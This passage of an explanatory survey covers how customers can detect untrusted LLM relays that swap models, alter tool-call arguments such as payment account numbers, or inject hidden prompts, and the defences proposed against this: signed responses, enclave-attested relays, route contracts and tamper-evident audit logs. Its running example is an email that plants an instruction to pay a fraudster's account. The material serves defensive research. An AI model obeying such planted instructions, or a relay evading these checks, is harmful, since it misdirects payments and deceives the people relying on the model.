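Fingerprinting also matched the model sold as GPT-5 at two services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but this match is doubtful too. Accuracy on a hard mathematics contest was only 2 to 8 points below the official service, while Qwen2.5-7B, a similar small model, scored 3.3% when Zhang and colleagues tested it directly. GLM-4-9B is therefore very unlikely to have answered all the mathematics questions. Either the fingerprint match was wrong or the services sent different requests to different models.

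Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% at the official service. A customer who checked only the fingerprint would have missed this drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm, that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

The researchers also used Model Equality Testing, which found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. To estimate both tests' error rates, they built six services, three honest and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These rates are far too low to explain all the mismatches, but they cover only three honest models and three known substitutions, so errors could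 be more common elsewhere.

Price was no guide to accuracy in this study either. With only 24 cases, though, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What a flag proves

A flag is evidence that the relay's answers differed from the official ones during the test. It does not identify the model or show that anyone intended to deceive. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Opus 5 got 6 of 40 answers right when told to refuse explicitly if it did not know, and 20 without that instruction. A hidden system prompt could therefore lower accuracy considerably even if the relay used the model it advertised.

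Refusals can have the same effect. In the second round, one relay's Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. When the researchers excluded refusals, the difference disappeared. The customer had still received worse service, but the results did not justify calling it model substitution.

The case that a relay substituted another model is stronger when several kinds of evidence agree, such as a fingerprint that matches a particular cheap model and lower accuracy on questions that model cannot answer. Even then, only a record of what the relay sent to the provider would be direct proof.

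Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a relay may replace too few answers for the test to detect, recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model, or change its supplier the next day. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers who cannot avoid a shadow API to repeat a few checks daily or every few thousand requests.

All these tests rely on patterns across many answers, so they are poorly suited to the payments clerk's problem. If a relay used the right model but changed one account number a month, its accuracy, wording and token counts would look normal.

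## Signatures and attestation between model and recipient

Statistical tests cannot catch a single changed account number, but the recipient could catch it if each response came with proof of what the model produced. The provider can supply this proof by signing its responses. Alternatively, the relay can run its software on hardware that reports which program is handling the traffic, so the recipient knows the program forwards messages unchanged.

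### Hashes, signatures and canonical form

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. The same message always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same text by comparing hashes.

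A hash alone does not stop a relay from tampering with a message, because the relay could change the message and calculate a new hash. To prevent this, the signer uses a private key to calculate a digital signature from the message's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, an attacker has no practical way to produce a valid signature for a different message.

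Hashes and signatures depend on the exact bytes of a message, and messages with the same meaning can have different bytes. Suppose the model produces the first of these lines and an honest relay delivers the second:

```
{"tool": "fill_payment_form", "invoice": 4471, "account": 20318846}
{"account":20318846,"invoice":4471,"tool":"fill_payment_form"}
```

The order of the fields and the spaces between them have no meaning in JSON, so an agent would do the same thing with either line. But the two lines have different hashes, so a signature on the first would fail verification for the second. Relays often introduce such differences as a side effect of parsing a message and writing it out again.

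A canonical form solves this problem. Before hashing, the signer and the checker each rewrite the message by the same rules, for example by sorting the fields alphabetically and removing optional spaces. Both lines above then become the second line, so their hashes match. If the relay had changed the account number, the hashes would still differ.

The rules also have to cover numbers, since 1 and 1.0 mean the same thing. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) uses an existing standard that writes both the same way. AEX also rejects messages in which a field name appears twice, because two programs might use different values for that field.

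### Signing too much and too little

Luo and colleagues used 439 pairs of original and altered responses to test how much of a response the provider should sign. A signature over the raw bytes failed if a relay reordered even one field. When the signature covered the prose, the check rejected every reformatted response. An agent with such a check would stop working on an honest relay, and its user would probably turn the check off.

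When the signature did not cover the executable fields, the check detected none of the attacks. For instance, if a provider signed a tool's name but not its arguments, a relay could still change the account number in a payment call.

Luo and colleagues designed their scheme, sign-c, to counter the tampering they demonstrated on Django and other coding tasks. It signs only the part of a response that determines what the agent does.

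### How sign-c works

The scheme adds a gateway in front of the model, on the provider's side, and a small program called a shim beside the agent, on the user's side. The relay sits between them. If the clerk's assistant could fill in payment forms, one exchange would work like this:

1. The shim signs the outgoing request with its own key. The gateway checks this signature before the model receives the request.
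2. The model responds with some prose and a tool call that fills in the form.
3. The gateway puts the executable part of the response into canonical form. This part consists of the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the "finish reason", a field that records why the model stopped.
4. The gateway signs four items together: b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩. Here s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request, c is the executable part of the response, κ converts a message to canonical form, and H is the hash function.
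5. The relay forwards the response and the signature.
6. The shim calculates the same four items from the request it sent and the response it received. It passes the tool call to the agent only if the signature is valid and all four items match.

The hash of the tool calls reveals a changed account number. The session and turn numbers stop the relay from delivering a genuine payment call again with its valid signature. The hash of the request stops the relay from answering one request with the signed response to another.

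It is less clear how much of a request the scheme protects. Luo and colleagues define the canonical form by tool calls and the finish reason, and the clerk's opening question contains neither. They do not list which parts of a request the hash covers. The hash would detect a changed invoice number in her question only if it also covered the question's wording.

### Detecting a missing signature

Luo and colleagues have the shim store, or "pin", the provider's public key in advance, along with a policy that the provider signs every response. An unsigned response then fails the check, just as a forged one does. If the shim checked signatures only when they were present, the relay could delete the signature and change the response undetected.

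The key has to reach the user by a path that the relay does not control, or the relay could supply its own key. The shim can fetch it directly from the provider's website. On a network where all traffic goes through the relay, the key can come with the shim's installation package, much as browsers come with a list of websites they must contact over an encrypted connection. Neither method protects a user who downloads the shim from the relay's operator.

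The relay can still refuse to forward a response, but the user will notice. The relay might also be able to replace the requested model with a cheaper one from the same provider. Luo and colleagues say that a provider needs only one key pair, and they leave the response's identity fields unsigned. The signature would therefore be valid for either model, and the shim would detect the swap only if the request hash covered the model's name.

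### Results and gaps

In replays of the earlier attacks, sign-c rejected all 353 altered programming solutions and all 58 altered Django patches. It rejected none of the 694 genuine responses in the AgentDojo test environment. But even if sign-c wrongly rejected 1 in 230 genuine responses, a sample of 694 would contain no false rejections about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent that makes several hundred calls a day would have one or two genuine responses rejected daily.

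Luo and colleagues tested only reordered fields and changed spacing. They did not test relays that reassemble responses streamed in small pieces or that translate between providers' message formats. Relays commonly do both, so false rejections could be more frequent in ordinary use than in the test.

The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, about two thirds of it for the gateway's signature. The model took a median of 17.8 seconds, so users would not notice the delay. The researchers ran the gateway themselves, on the same relay program they had used for the attack. The experiment shows that the scheme works technically, but no model provider took part.

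The biggest gap is that Sign-c does not sign the prose in a response, so a relay could change the account number in the sentence the clerk reads without invalidating the signature. Agents that run code from the free text of a response would also need a broader canonical form.

An optional layer of sign-c encrypts the message body between the shim and the gateway, leaving only routing fields, such as the model's name, readable. The encryption is authenticated, so altered text fails to decrypt, which should protect the prose as well. Luo and colleagues do not claim this and still list unauthenticated prose as a limitation. Encryption would also prevent the relay from shortening long conversations or repairing faulty JSON.

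### Comparison with email and web standards

Email has a similar problem, since messages pass through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient runs. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard for signing email, the sender's mail system signs the text and selected headers, and publishes its public key under its domain name. The recipient's mail system can then check that nobody has changed the signed parts. HTTP Message Signatures, a more recent standard, lets web services sign chosen parts of a request or response. Guan notes that the signature on a response can also cover parts of the request it answers, as in sign-c.

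Luo and colleagues took the idea of selective signing from DKIM. They argue that neither standard is enough for AI agents, because their canonical forms do not allow for the way relays rewrite tool calls, and because a relay can remove the signature unnoticed. To deal with signature removal, email needed a further standard, DMARC, which lets a domain's owner publish what recipients should do with messages that fail authentication. The pinned policy in sign-c has the same purpose.

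### Signing permitted changes

AEX, Guan's proposal, covers the whole response, including the prose. The signer adds a field to the JSON response containing a signed statement that links a hash of the request to a hash of the rest of the response. If a relay changed the account number in the assistant's sentence, the response would no longer match the signed hash.

Since relays sometimes add harmless fields to a request, such as a tracking number, the client can choose how much of the request the hash covers. The hash can cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only the fields the client lists. If the client lists fields, the hash also records which of them were absent, so if a client lists the "tools" field but offers no tools, a relay that adds a web search tool causes a mismatch.

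In AEX, each intermediary that is allowed to change a message signs a receipt containing the message's hashes before and after the change and a label for the rule it applied. Suppose a provider signs a response that is missing a bracket, and a relay repairs it. The client receives the provider's signature on the original hash, the relay's receipt, and the repaired response. It checks that the receipt's first hash matches the one the provider signed and that the second matches the repaired response.

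But the client receives only the hash of the original response, so it cannot check whether the change was reasonable. If the relay's repair also removed a warning that the supplier had two accounts, the receipt would still be valid. A dishonest relay on the client's trusted list could sign a receipt for changing the account number. The client would accept the response, though the receipt would help an investigator identify who made the change.

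Anyone can publish a public key, so the client has to decide which signers to trust. If it trusts just a relay's signature, AEX shows only that the relay signed the response.

Streamed responses need extra care because an agent may act on an early piece before the response is complete. The provider can sign checkpoints along the way, which let the client verify the text received so far, provided nobody alters the stream. If an intermediary changes the stream, even just by dividing it differently, the client has to wait and verify the complete response.

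Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulated model. The median time to verify a response was 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the number of signatures and changes. These figures exclude network delays, and no one has tested whether independently written implementations work together.

### How hardware can vouch for a relay

Checking a provider's signature requires the provider's cooperation. Trusted hardware removes that requirement by making the relay itself verifiable. Some processors and cloud services can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or modify. The hardware calculates a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program loaded into the enclave. It then uses a key that traces back to the hardware's maker to sign a document containing the measurement. This signed document is called an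 attestation.

An attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program is trustworthy. A relay operator could load a program that changes account numbers and get a genuine attestation for it. The user has to know which measurement to expect and have a reason to trust the program it identifies.

Xie and colleagues built a relay called AEGIS on this principle. Only the part that handles readable messages runs in the enclave. The rest, such as billing and choosing a provider account, runs on the operator's ordinary computer.

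1. The operator publishes the enclave program's source code with instructions for building it, and records the release in a public log.
2. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reviews the code and builds it. The build always produces the same measurement from the same code, so the user can store that measurement for later comparison.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the user's computer sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, the random number and a hash of its TLS certificate, the document that identifies it on the encrypted connection.
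4. The user's program checks all three. If any is wrong, it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the response unchanged.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation. The certificate hash shows that the encrypted connection ends in that enclave. Without the hash, the operator could present a real enclave's attestation while decrypting the traffic on an ordinary computer.

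Xie and colleagues prove mathematically that, if the program forwards messages faithfully, an operator can alter a message only by breaking the enclave's protection or one of the two encrypted connections. In their tests, AEGIS blocked all four classes of attack that had worked on an ordinary relay.

### Who checks the relay's code

The proof assumes that the enclave program is faithful, so the guarantee depends on somebody finding any malicious code in it. Xie and colleagues made the program easier to review by keeping it to 851 lines. To test whether software could review it, they planted ten violations of the program's security rules and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Ten flaws are a small sample, though, and a dishonest operator would try much harder to hide a flaw.

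The program is short because it only passes messages along. It does not translate between message formats, shorten conversations or repair answers. A customer who uses a relay for those services would have to do without them or run them on their own computer.

Users must also trust the enclave's maker, which was Amazon in this prototype, and the companies that issue certificates for providers' websites. Xie and colleagues do not address physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer secrets from its behaviour. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which may be enough to reconstruct part of a streamed response.

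The protection ends where the enclave's connection to the provider ends. One of the three services the researchers connected to was OpenRouter, which is itself a relay. AEGIS can show that OpenRouter received the request unchanged, but not what OpenRouter sent on.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding program took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the enclave accounts for 2 milliseconds of the delay. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Large requests take longer to encrypt and copy, and AEGIS added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request.

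Some AI services put the model in an enclave too. A user can then verify the software that generates the answer as well as the software that forwards it, but only for models that the service itself hosts.

### Verifying the route and the bill

AEGIS lets the operator choose the provider account. Customers may care about that choice, because a relay can claim that the preferred provider was unavailable and use a cheaper one. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) lets the customer set rules for the choice.

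The customer sends a contract with each request. It lists the permitted routes, each with a provider, model, account and web address. It also states where the relay may start, which failures allow it to switch routes, how many attempts it may make, and which price list applies. A program in an enclave combines these rules with the operator's own and uses only routes that both sets of rules allow.

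Suppose the contract requires the relay to start with provider A and permits provider B only after a temporary failure, such as a timeout.

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| A answered | Accepted |
| A timed out, then B answered | Accepted |
| B answered without an attempt at A | Rejected |
| A failed permanently, then B answered | Rejected |
| A timed out, then B answered from a different web address | Rejected |

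A list of approved providers would allow both A and B, so it could not distinguish the second row from the third.

After the response, the enclave signs a closing record containing every attempt, a hash of the response, the token counts the provider reported, and the expected charge. The customer's software compares the record with the contract, the original request, and the response it received. When the researchers removed a failed first attempt from a record, the check rejected it.

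The expected charge is

charge = (pᵢ(nᵢ − n_c) + p_c n_c + pₒnₒ) / 1,000,000,

where nᵢ is the number of input tokens, n_c is the number of those that were cached, nₒ is the number of output tokens, and each p is the corresponding price per million. For example, take a request with 1,000 input tokens, 400 of them cached, and 200 output tokens. At prices of $5, $0.50 and $25, it should cost (3,000 + 200 + 5,000) / 1,000,000 = $0.0082.

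This scheme could help explain the extra input tokens that Wu and colleagues found at five relays. The enclave builds the request to the provider from the customer's request, so the operator cannot secretly add a long system prompt. It also reads the token count directly from the provider's response, so the operator cannot inflate it. If the count were still too high, the cause would be the provider or its way of counting. The scheme cannot show whether the provider counted correctly or which model it ran.

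The operator can withhold the closing record, leaving the customer with a response they cannot confirm. Wang and Tian therefore advise that applications display text as it arrives but wait for the record before doing anything irreversible, such as making a payment.

The record can also reveal information, because a hash does not hide a message that somebody can guess. If the clerk always uses the same sentence and only the four-digit invoice number changes, there are 10,000 possibilities. Anyone who has the hash and knows the rest of the request can try them all. Guan recommends including a long random number from the client in the hashed data, so that an outsider who does not know the number cannot test guesses.

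In tests on one computer without an enclave, the scheme's 95th-percentile response time was 0.442 milliseconds longer than an ordinary gateway's. In Amazon's enclaves, checking the attestation and opening the encrypted session each took between 4 and 5 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Only 30 requests to a real model went through the enclave version, and each contract permitted only one route. Wang and Tian tested switching between providers only with simulated responses.

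Proof takes longer if the relay selects a model for each question and must keep its private data hidden. *VeriRouter* (2026) describes a method for verifying such a relay. The method adds 4.08 seconds when the relay selects a model at every turn and 0.11 seconds when the relay keeps one model for the whole session.

The four main schemes require cooperation from different parties and leave different risks:

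| Scheme | Who must take part | Whom or what the recipient must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | Provider and user | The provider, and the source of the pinned key | A relay changes the prose |
| AEX | A signer (ideally the provider), every intermediary that makes permitted changes, and the client | Every signer on the client's list | A trusted intermediary signs a harmful change |
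| AEGIS | Relay operator and user | The enclave's maker, the reviewed code, certificate issuers and the provider | The operator chooses an account the user would not have chosen |
| Wang and Tian's scheme | Relay operator and user | The enclave's maker, the approved program and the provider | The provider runs a different model from the one it names |

### Whether providers sign responses today

Fastowski and colleagues write that companies' gateways often sign responses, but Luo and colleagues write that providers attach nothing to a response that would let a client verify its integrity. For a response that passes through an outside relay, Luo and colleagues' account has better support.

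Fastowski and colleagues cite no source for their statement and name no provider. Their statement is also about gateways, which may belong to the company that uses the model. A gateway's signature covers only the path from the gateway to the recipient. If a relay changes the account number before the response reaches the gateway, the gateway signs the wrong number.

Their example of a signature is HMAC, a code calculated from a message and a secret key that the sender and the recipient share. This works well between two programs in the same company, but anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one. If a provider based the key on the customer's account, a relay that holds the account's credentials could calculate a valid code for an altered response.

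Other research from 2026 also treats provider signatures as a future development. Guan presents AEX as a proposal, and Wu and colleagues note that such schemes need support from a provider or a forwarding service. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to work without provider signatures because users cannot count on providers to add them. None of these papers systematically reviews providers' current documentation, so a provider may offer signatures that the researchers missed. But customers should assume a provider's responses are unsigned unless it publishes a key and a way to check signatures.

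The technical work for a provider would be modest. Luo and colleagues suggest that the provider put a signature in a header of each response and publish its public key on its website. Existing applications would ignore the signature and continue to work.

### Valid signatures on false answers

A signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since, but not that the message is true. If a fraudster's email caused the model to give the clerk a false account number, the provider would still sign the answer. Every check on the way back would succeed, and the clerk might trust the number more because the software marked the response as verified.

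If someone altered a question before it reached the provider, the provider would still sign the answer, as Fastowski and colleagues warned. A signature that also covers the request would expose the alteration, because the hash of the altered question would not match the hash of the question the client sent.

But that protection begins only when the client's software signs or hashes the request. If someone had already changed the supplier's bank details in the accounts system, the application would put the false details into the request, and the hashes would still match at every step.

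A matching request hash also doesn't show everything the model received. Providers add their own instructions to a request after it arrives, and Guan lists hidden prompts and private document searches among the things AEX cannot rule out. AEGIS has the same limit, as does Wang and Tian's scheme, because both treat the provider as an ordinary web service outside the enclave.

On the clerk's computer, the protection ends when the checking program passes the response to the application. A malicious browser extension could then change the account number on her screen, even though the response had passed every check.

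## Records that allow an exchange to be reconstructed

If the clerk pays invoice 4471 and the supplier asks three weeks later where its money is, her company has to find out how a false account number reached her. A signature can show that a message is unchanged, but only if somebody kept the message, and it cannot show why an answer was already false when the provider signed it. An investigator needs records from several points on the path and a way to match them.

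### What each party needs to record

| Party | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The request exactly as sent, its settings, the time and a unique identifier | What the company asked |
| Relay | Hashes of every message it received and sent, and each change it made | Where a change happened and whether it had a legitimate purpose |
| Provider | The request as it arrived; the complete context, with the source of each segment; the versions of the system prompt and the model; the sampling settings; the response as produced | What the model read and wrote |
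| Recipient | The response as obtained, and any actions its software ran | What the clerk or the agent acted on |

The provider needs to record both the request it received and the context it gave the model. It adds its own instructions to the request, so the two have different hashes even without tampering. Comparing the recorded request with the caller's copy reveals changes made in transit, while the context shows the model's input.

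Sampling settings control how the provider's software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable ones more often.

A provider usually cannot tell where a document came from. It receives an invoice as part of a message from the company's application, and only the application can determine whether the text came from the accounts system or a stranger's email. The application therefore has to label each piece of text with its source when retrieving it. CaMeL's interpreter already attaches such labels to enforce its policies, so a company using CaMeL could keep them as records.

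Notes that an agent saves for later also need a label that includes the identifier of the exchange in which the agent wrote them, because an attack may take effect long after the attacker planted the text.

If every answer carried the version of its system prompt, an unauthorised edit like the one that affected Grok would show up as a version nobody had approved. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes recording changes to models, data and deployments along with their approvals. An investigator who knew that an answer used version 12 of a prompt could then look up who had authorised that version.

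An investigator needs a shared identifier to match the four parties' records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that every participant record its own behaviour and pass a trace identifier along with each message. Each record also refers to the event that led to it, so an auditor can follow the chain from the user's wish to the final action. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight, and the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, but the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

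### What ordinary logs leave out

Many applications log the conversation as the user sees it. If the application shortened the conversation before calling the model, an investigator who reads the full transcript may conclude that the model ignored a warning it never received. To prevent this mistake, the application has to log the shortened version or the list of messages it removed. If a relay shortened the conversation, only the relay and the provider have the shortened version.

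The log also needs images as the model received them, or the originals together with the exact software and settings that processed them.

Providers often stream a response, sending it in pieces while the model is still generating it. The application joins the pieces and may log only the joined text. If the connection fails halfway, the provider's record may contain a complete answer even though the user saw only the first half. An agent may also run a tool call before the rest of the response arrives. To reconstruct what the agent had received when it ran the call, an investigator needs the order of the pieces and the time each arrived.

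Some applications and relays store whole answers and return them when somebody repeats a question, whereas a provider's cache usually only saves computation on repeated input. When a stored answer is returned, the model doesn't run, so the provider has no record of the exchange. If the stored answer contains a false account number, the clerk may still receive it after the company has deleted the forged invoice. The log has to show that the answer came from a cache and identify the exchange that first produced it.

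If an application gets no reply in time, it may retry the request, and the model may then answer twice, with different words or numbers. Each attempt needs its own identifier, or the log cannot show which answer reached the clerk.

### Locating a change with four hashes

Suppose the assistant has already fetched the invoice, so the application's next request contains both the clerk's question and the invoice text. The supplier's account number is 20318846, and the fraudster's is 77150293. The company keeps hashes of the request it sent and the response it received, while the provider keeps hashes of the request it received and the response it produced.

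The hashes in this table are invented and four characters long, whereas a SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64. As with real hashes, identical texts have identical values.

| What happened | Request sent (company) | Request received (provider) | Response produced (provider) | Response obtained (company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 3f9a | 3f9a | 6c41 | 6c41 |
| The relay changed the number in the invoice | 3f9a | **d207** | e95b | e95b |
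| The relay changed the number in the answer | 3f9a | 3f9a | 6c41 | **e95b** |
| The company had received a forged invoice | d207 | d207 | e95b | e95b |
| An email contained a hidden instruction | a53c | a53c | e95b | e95b |

In the second row, the two request hashes differ, so the text changed somewhere between the company and the provider. The response hashes match, which means the model itself wrote the false number after reading the altered invoice. In the third row, the request hashes match and the response hashes differ, so the change happened after the model answered correctly. If the path included several relays that kept accurate records, the investigator could find the first record with the new hash and narrow the search to the step just before it.

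A dishonest relay can falsify its own record, but the false entry will contradict another party's. In the second row, if the relay recorded that it had forwarded 3f9a, its entry would contradict the provider's record. If it recorded that it had received d207, its entry would contradict the company's. The contradiction alone does not show who is lying. If the provider signed a hash of the request it received, as in AEX, the company could reject the answer before anyone acted on it.

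The provider's two hashes are the same in the second and fourth rows, so the provider cannot tell from its own records whether a relay altered a genuine invoice or the company sent a forged one. Of the four records, only the company's copy of the request distinguishes the two cases.

If a browser extension changed the number on the clerk's screen, the hashes would be those in the first row. The company would then see that the application received the correct answer, and could investigate the clerk's computer.

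### When every hash matches

In the last two rows, nobody altered anything on the way, so comparing hashes will not reveal the cause. The investigator has to open the context and look for the false number. For the email with the hidden instruction, the relevant segments might look like this:

| Segment | Source label | Account number in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tool instructions | Added by the provider | None |
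| System prompt | Company, version 12 | None |
| Question | Clerk | None |
| Invoice 4471 | Accounts system | 20318846 |
| Email | Outside sender, found by mailbox search | 77150293, with an instruction to use it |

The false number appears in only one segment, whose label identifies a message from outside the company. In the case of the forged invoice, the context would contain no instruction. The investigator would find 77150293 in an invoice labeled something such as "attachment from an unknown sender", whereas a genuine invoice would have a verified supplier's label.

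The search has to cover everything the model received, including invisible characters and any text in the processed images.

If the number instead comes from the accounts system, the label leads to a source the company trusts. The next step is to check that system's own history, which should show who edited the supplier's bank details. If the number appears nowhere in the context, the likely cause is a model error or poisoned training data, but these records would not show which.

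A label shows where text came from but not whether the model relied on it. Reliance is easy to judge when a false number appears in only one segment, and harder when the model chose badly between several sources or combined them. The application also has to store labels separately from the text. If it wrote "source: accounts system" into the context as ordinary words, an attacker could put the same words in an email.

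### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Anyone who can edit a log can remove the evidence from it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' tool calls, gives a typical construction. If rₙ is the content of entry n in canonical form, the hash of that entry is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ).

If somebody changes the account number in entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, including whether it comes from a missing entry or a changed one.

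But an administrator who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash to produce an internally consistent chain. This takes an ordinary computer only seconds for a million entries. The administrator can also delete the last ten entries and leave a valid, shorter chain. To detect either change, someone outside the administrator's control needs a copy of the latest hash from before the edit.

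To check one entry in a chain of a million, an auditor may have to process all of the entries that follow it, including other customers' records. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, the calculation is:

```
h12   = H(h1, h2)        h34   = H(h3, h4)
h56   = H(h5, h6)        h78   = H(h7, h8)
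h1234 = H(h12, h34)      h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor calculates h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the entry is genuine, and the auditor has not had to read any other entry.

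Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which proofs for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes.

Engineers have used this design on a large scale since well before AI agents existed. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, records the certificates that identify websites on encrypted connections. A log's operator can show that a certificate is in the log and can also supply a consistency proof, which shows that the current log contains all earlier entries unchanged. According to *Right to History*, these logs now protect billions of certificates.

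### Outside witnesses

A Merkle tree has the same weakness as a chain if its operator is the only one who keeps the root. A dishonest operator could maintain two logs, show one to the customer and the other to the auditor, and give each a valid proof. Witnesses guard against this by storing the published roots and comparing them. If two people have different roots for the same log at the same size, the operator has shown them different versions of the log.

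A witness needs only the root, so the company does not have to publish its invoices. The company could send the root of its log every hour to a timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals records of agents' work, combines these timestamps with a separate Merkle log for each customer. *Agent Flight Recorder* and similar proposals would write the hashes to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain.

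*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes the result as proof of existence and integrity. A timestamp from 2 October shows that the record existed by that date and has not changed since. It does not show that the record was accurate, because a relay can write a false entry and have it timestamped a second later. Early timestamps still help, because the relay's operator has to commit to a false entry before knowing which exchanges anyone will investigate or what the other records contain.

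### Why a suspect's own log settles little

An investigator learns almost nothing from a perfect log showing that the relay forwarded everything unchanged, because a dishonest relay could easily create the same log an honest one would have. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the general point that an append-only log run by the operator does not remove the need to trust that operator. An entry against its author's interest is more convincing. If the relay's own log showed that it had replaced an account number, the investigator would have little reason to doubt it.

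Proposals for agent logs often assume that the agent can't be trusted and have another party keep the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself can be useful for monitoring, but that the agent's operator could dispute them if a third party relied on them as evidence. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, has the platform that runs the log sign every entry, so that an agent cannot forge its own history.

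These designs work less well when the party suspected of tampering also keeps the records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends that a component separate from the agent, such as an API gateway, write the records. The draft assumes that this component has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but a relay is a gateway, and a relay that tampers with responses has a reason to hide it. A gateway's records are therefore good evidence of what an agent did, but poor evidence that the gateway itself did not tamper with the exchange.

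In the invoice case, the company holds the first and last of the four hashes and the provider holds the two in the middle. If an employee altered the company's log to hide a mistake, the provider's record of the request would contradict it. The record of what the model produced is more vulnerable, because only the provider has it. If the model had made an error, the provider could claim that it sent a correct answer and shift the blame to the relay. If the provider had signed the response, the company would have proof of what the provider sent.

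Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in every role colluding. They recommend using more than one transparency log where a single compromised log would be a serious risk.

### Why rerunning the request is weak evidence

An investigator with incomplete records can send the same question again to see whether the same account number comes back, but usually controls only some of the conditions that determine the output. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a model would produce the same output if its weights, the context, the sampling method, the random numbers and the numerical details of the computation all stayed the same.

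The context is the easiest to hold constant, if somebody recorded it. When an agent repeats the whole task, the fraudster's web page may have disappeared or a colleague may have corrected the supplier's record. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend replaying the recorded tool results instead of fetching new ones.

A customer has less control over the model. The provider may have updated or retired it, and may not tell customers about smaller changes to its software. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warned in its 2024 documentation that identical requests could give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI let customers set a seed and included a "system fingerprint" in its responses to help them track changes. A customer can tell from a changed fingerprint that a rerun may not be comparable, but cannot use it to restore the old system.

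Even with the same model and a temperature of zero, answers can vary because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example, in which the order of the additions changes the result:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

In the first line, the computer rounds away the 0.1 when it adds it to a much larger number. A language model performs many additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. When other customers send more requests, the clerk's request may join a larger batch, which may slightly change the scores for the next token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ too.

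Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending one request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then began to diverge. When the researchers used software that performs the additions in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

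Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model one at a time and in batches of 32, then compared the most likely next token at 32,640 positions. The token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and at none when they repeated the run without a batch. In a separate test with a coarser number format, it changed at 320 positions.

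These rates are low for one token but add up over an answer. If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 300 tokens would be

1 − (1 − 0.0019)³⁰⁰ ≈ 43%.

When the researchers had a small model write answers to mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training reduced this to 38.1% but made the model somewhat less accurate.

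Commercial services can also return different outputs for the same request. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time when researchers repeated requests at a temperature of zero. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from OpenAI's API still differed when the seed was fixed, although the differences were rare and occurred at only a few positions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors also affect the output. The effect was greatest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps, because a small early difference can change the rest of the chain.

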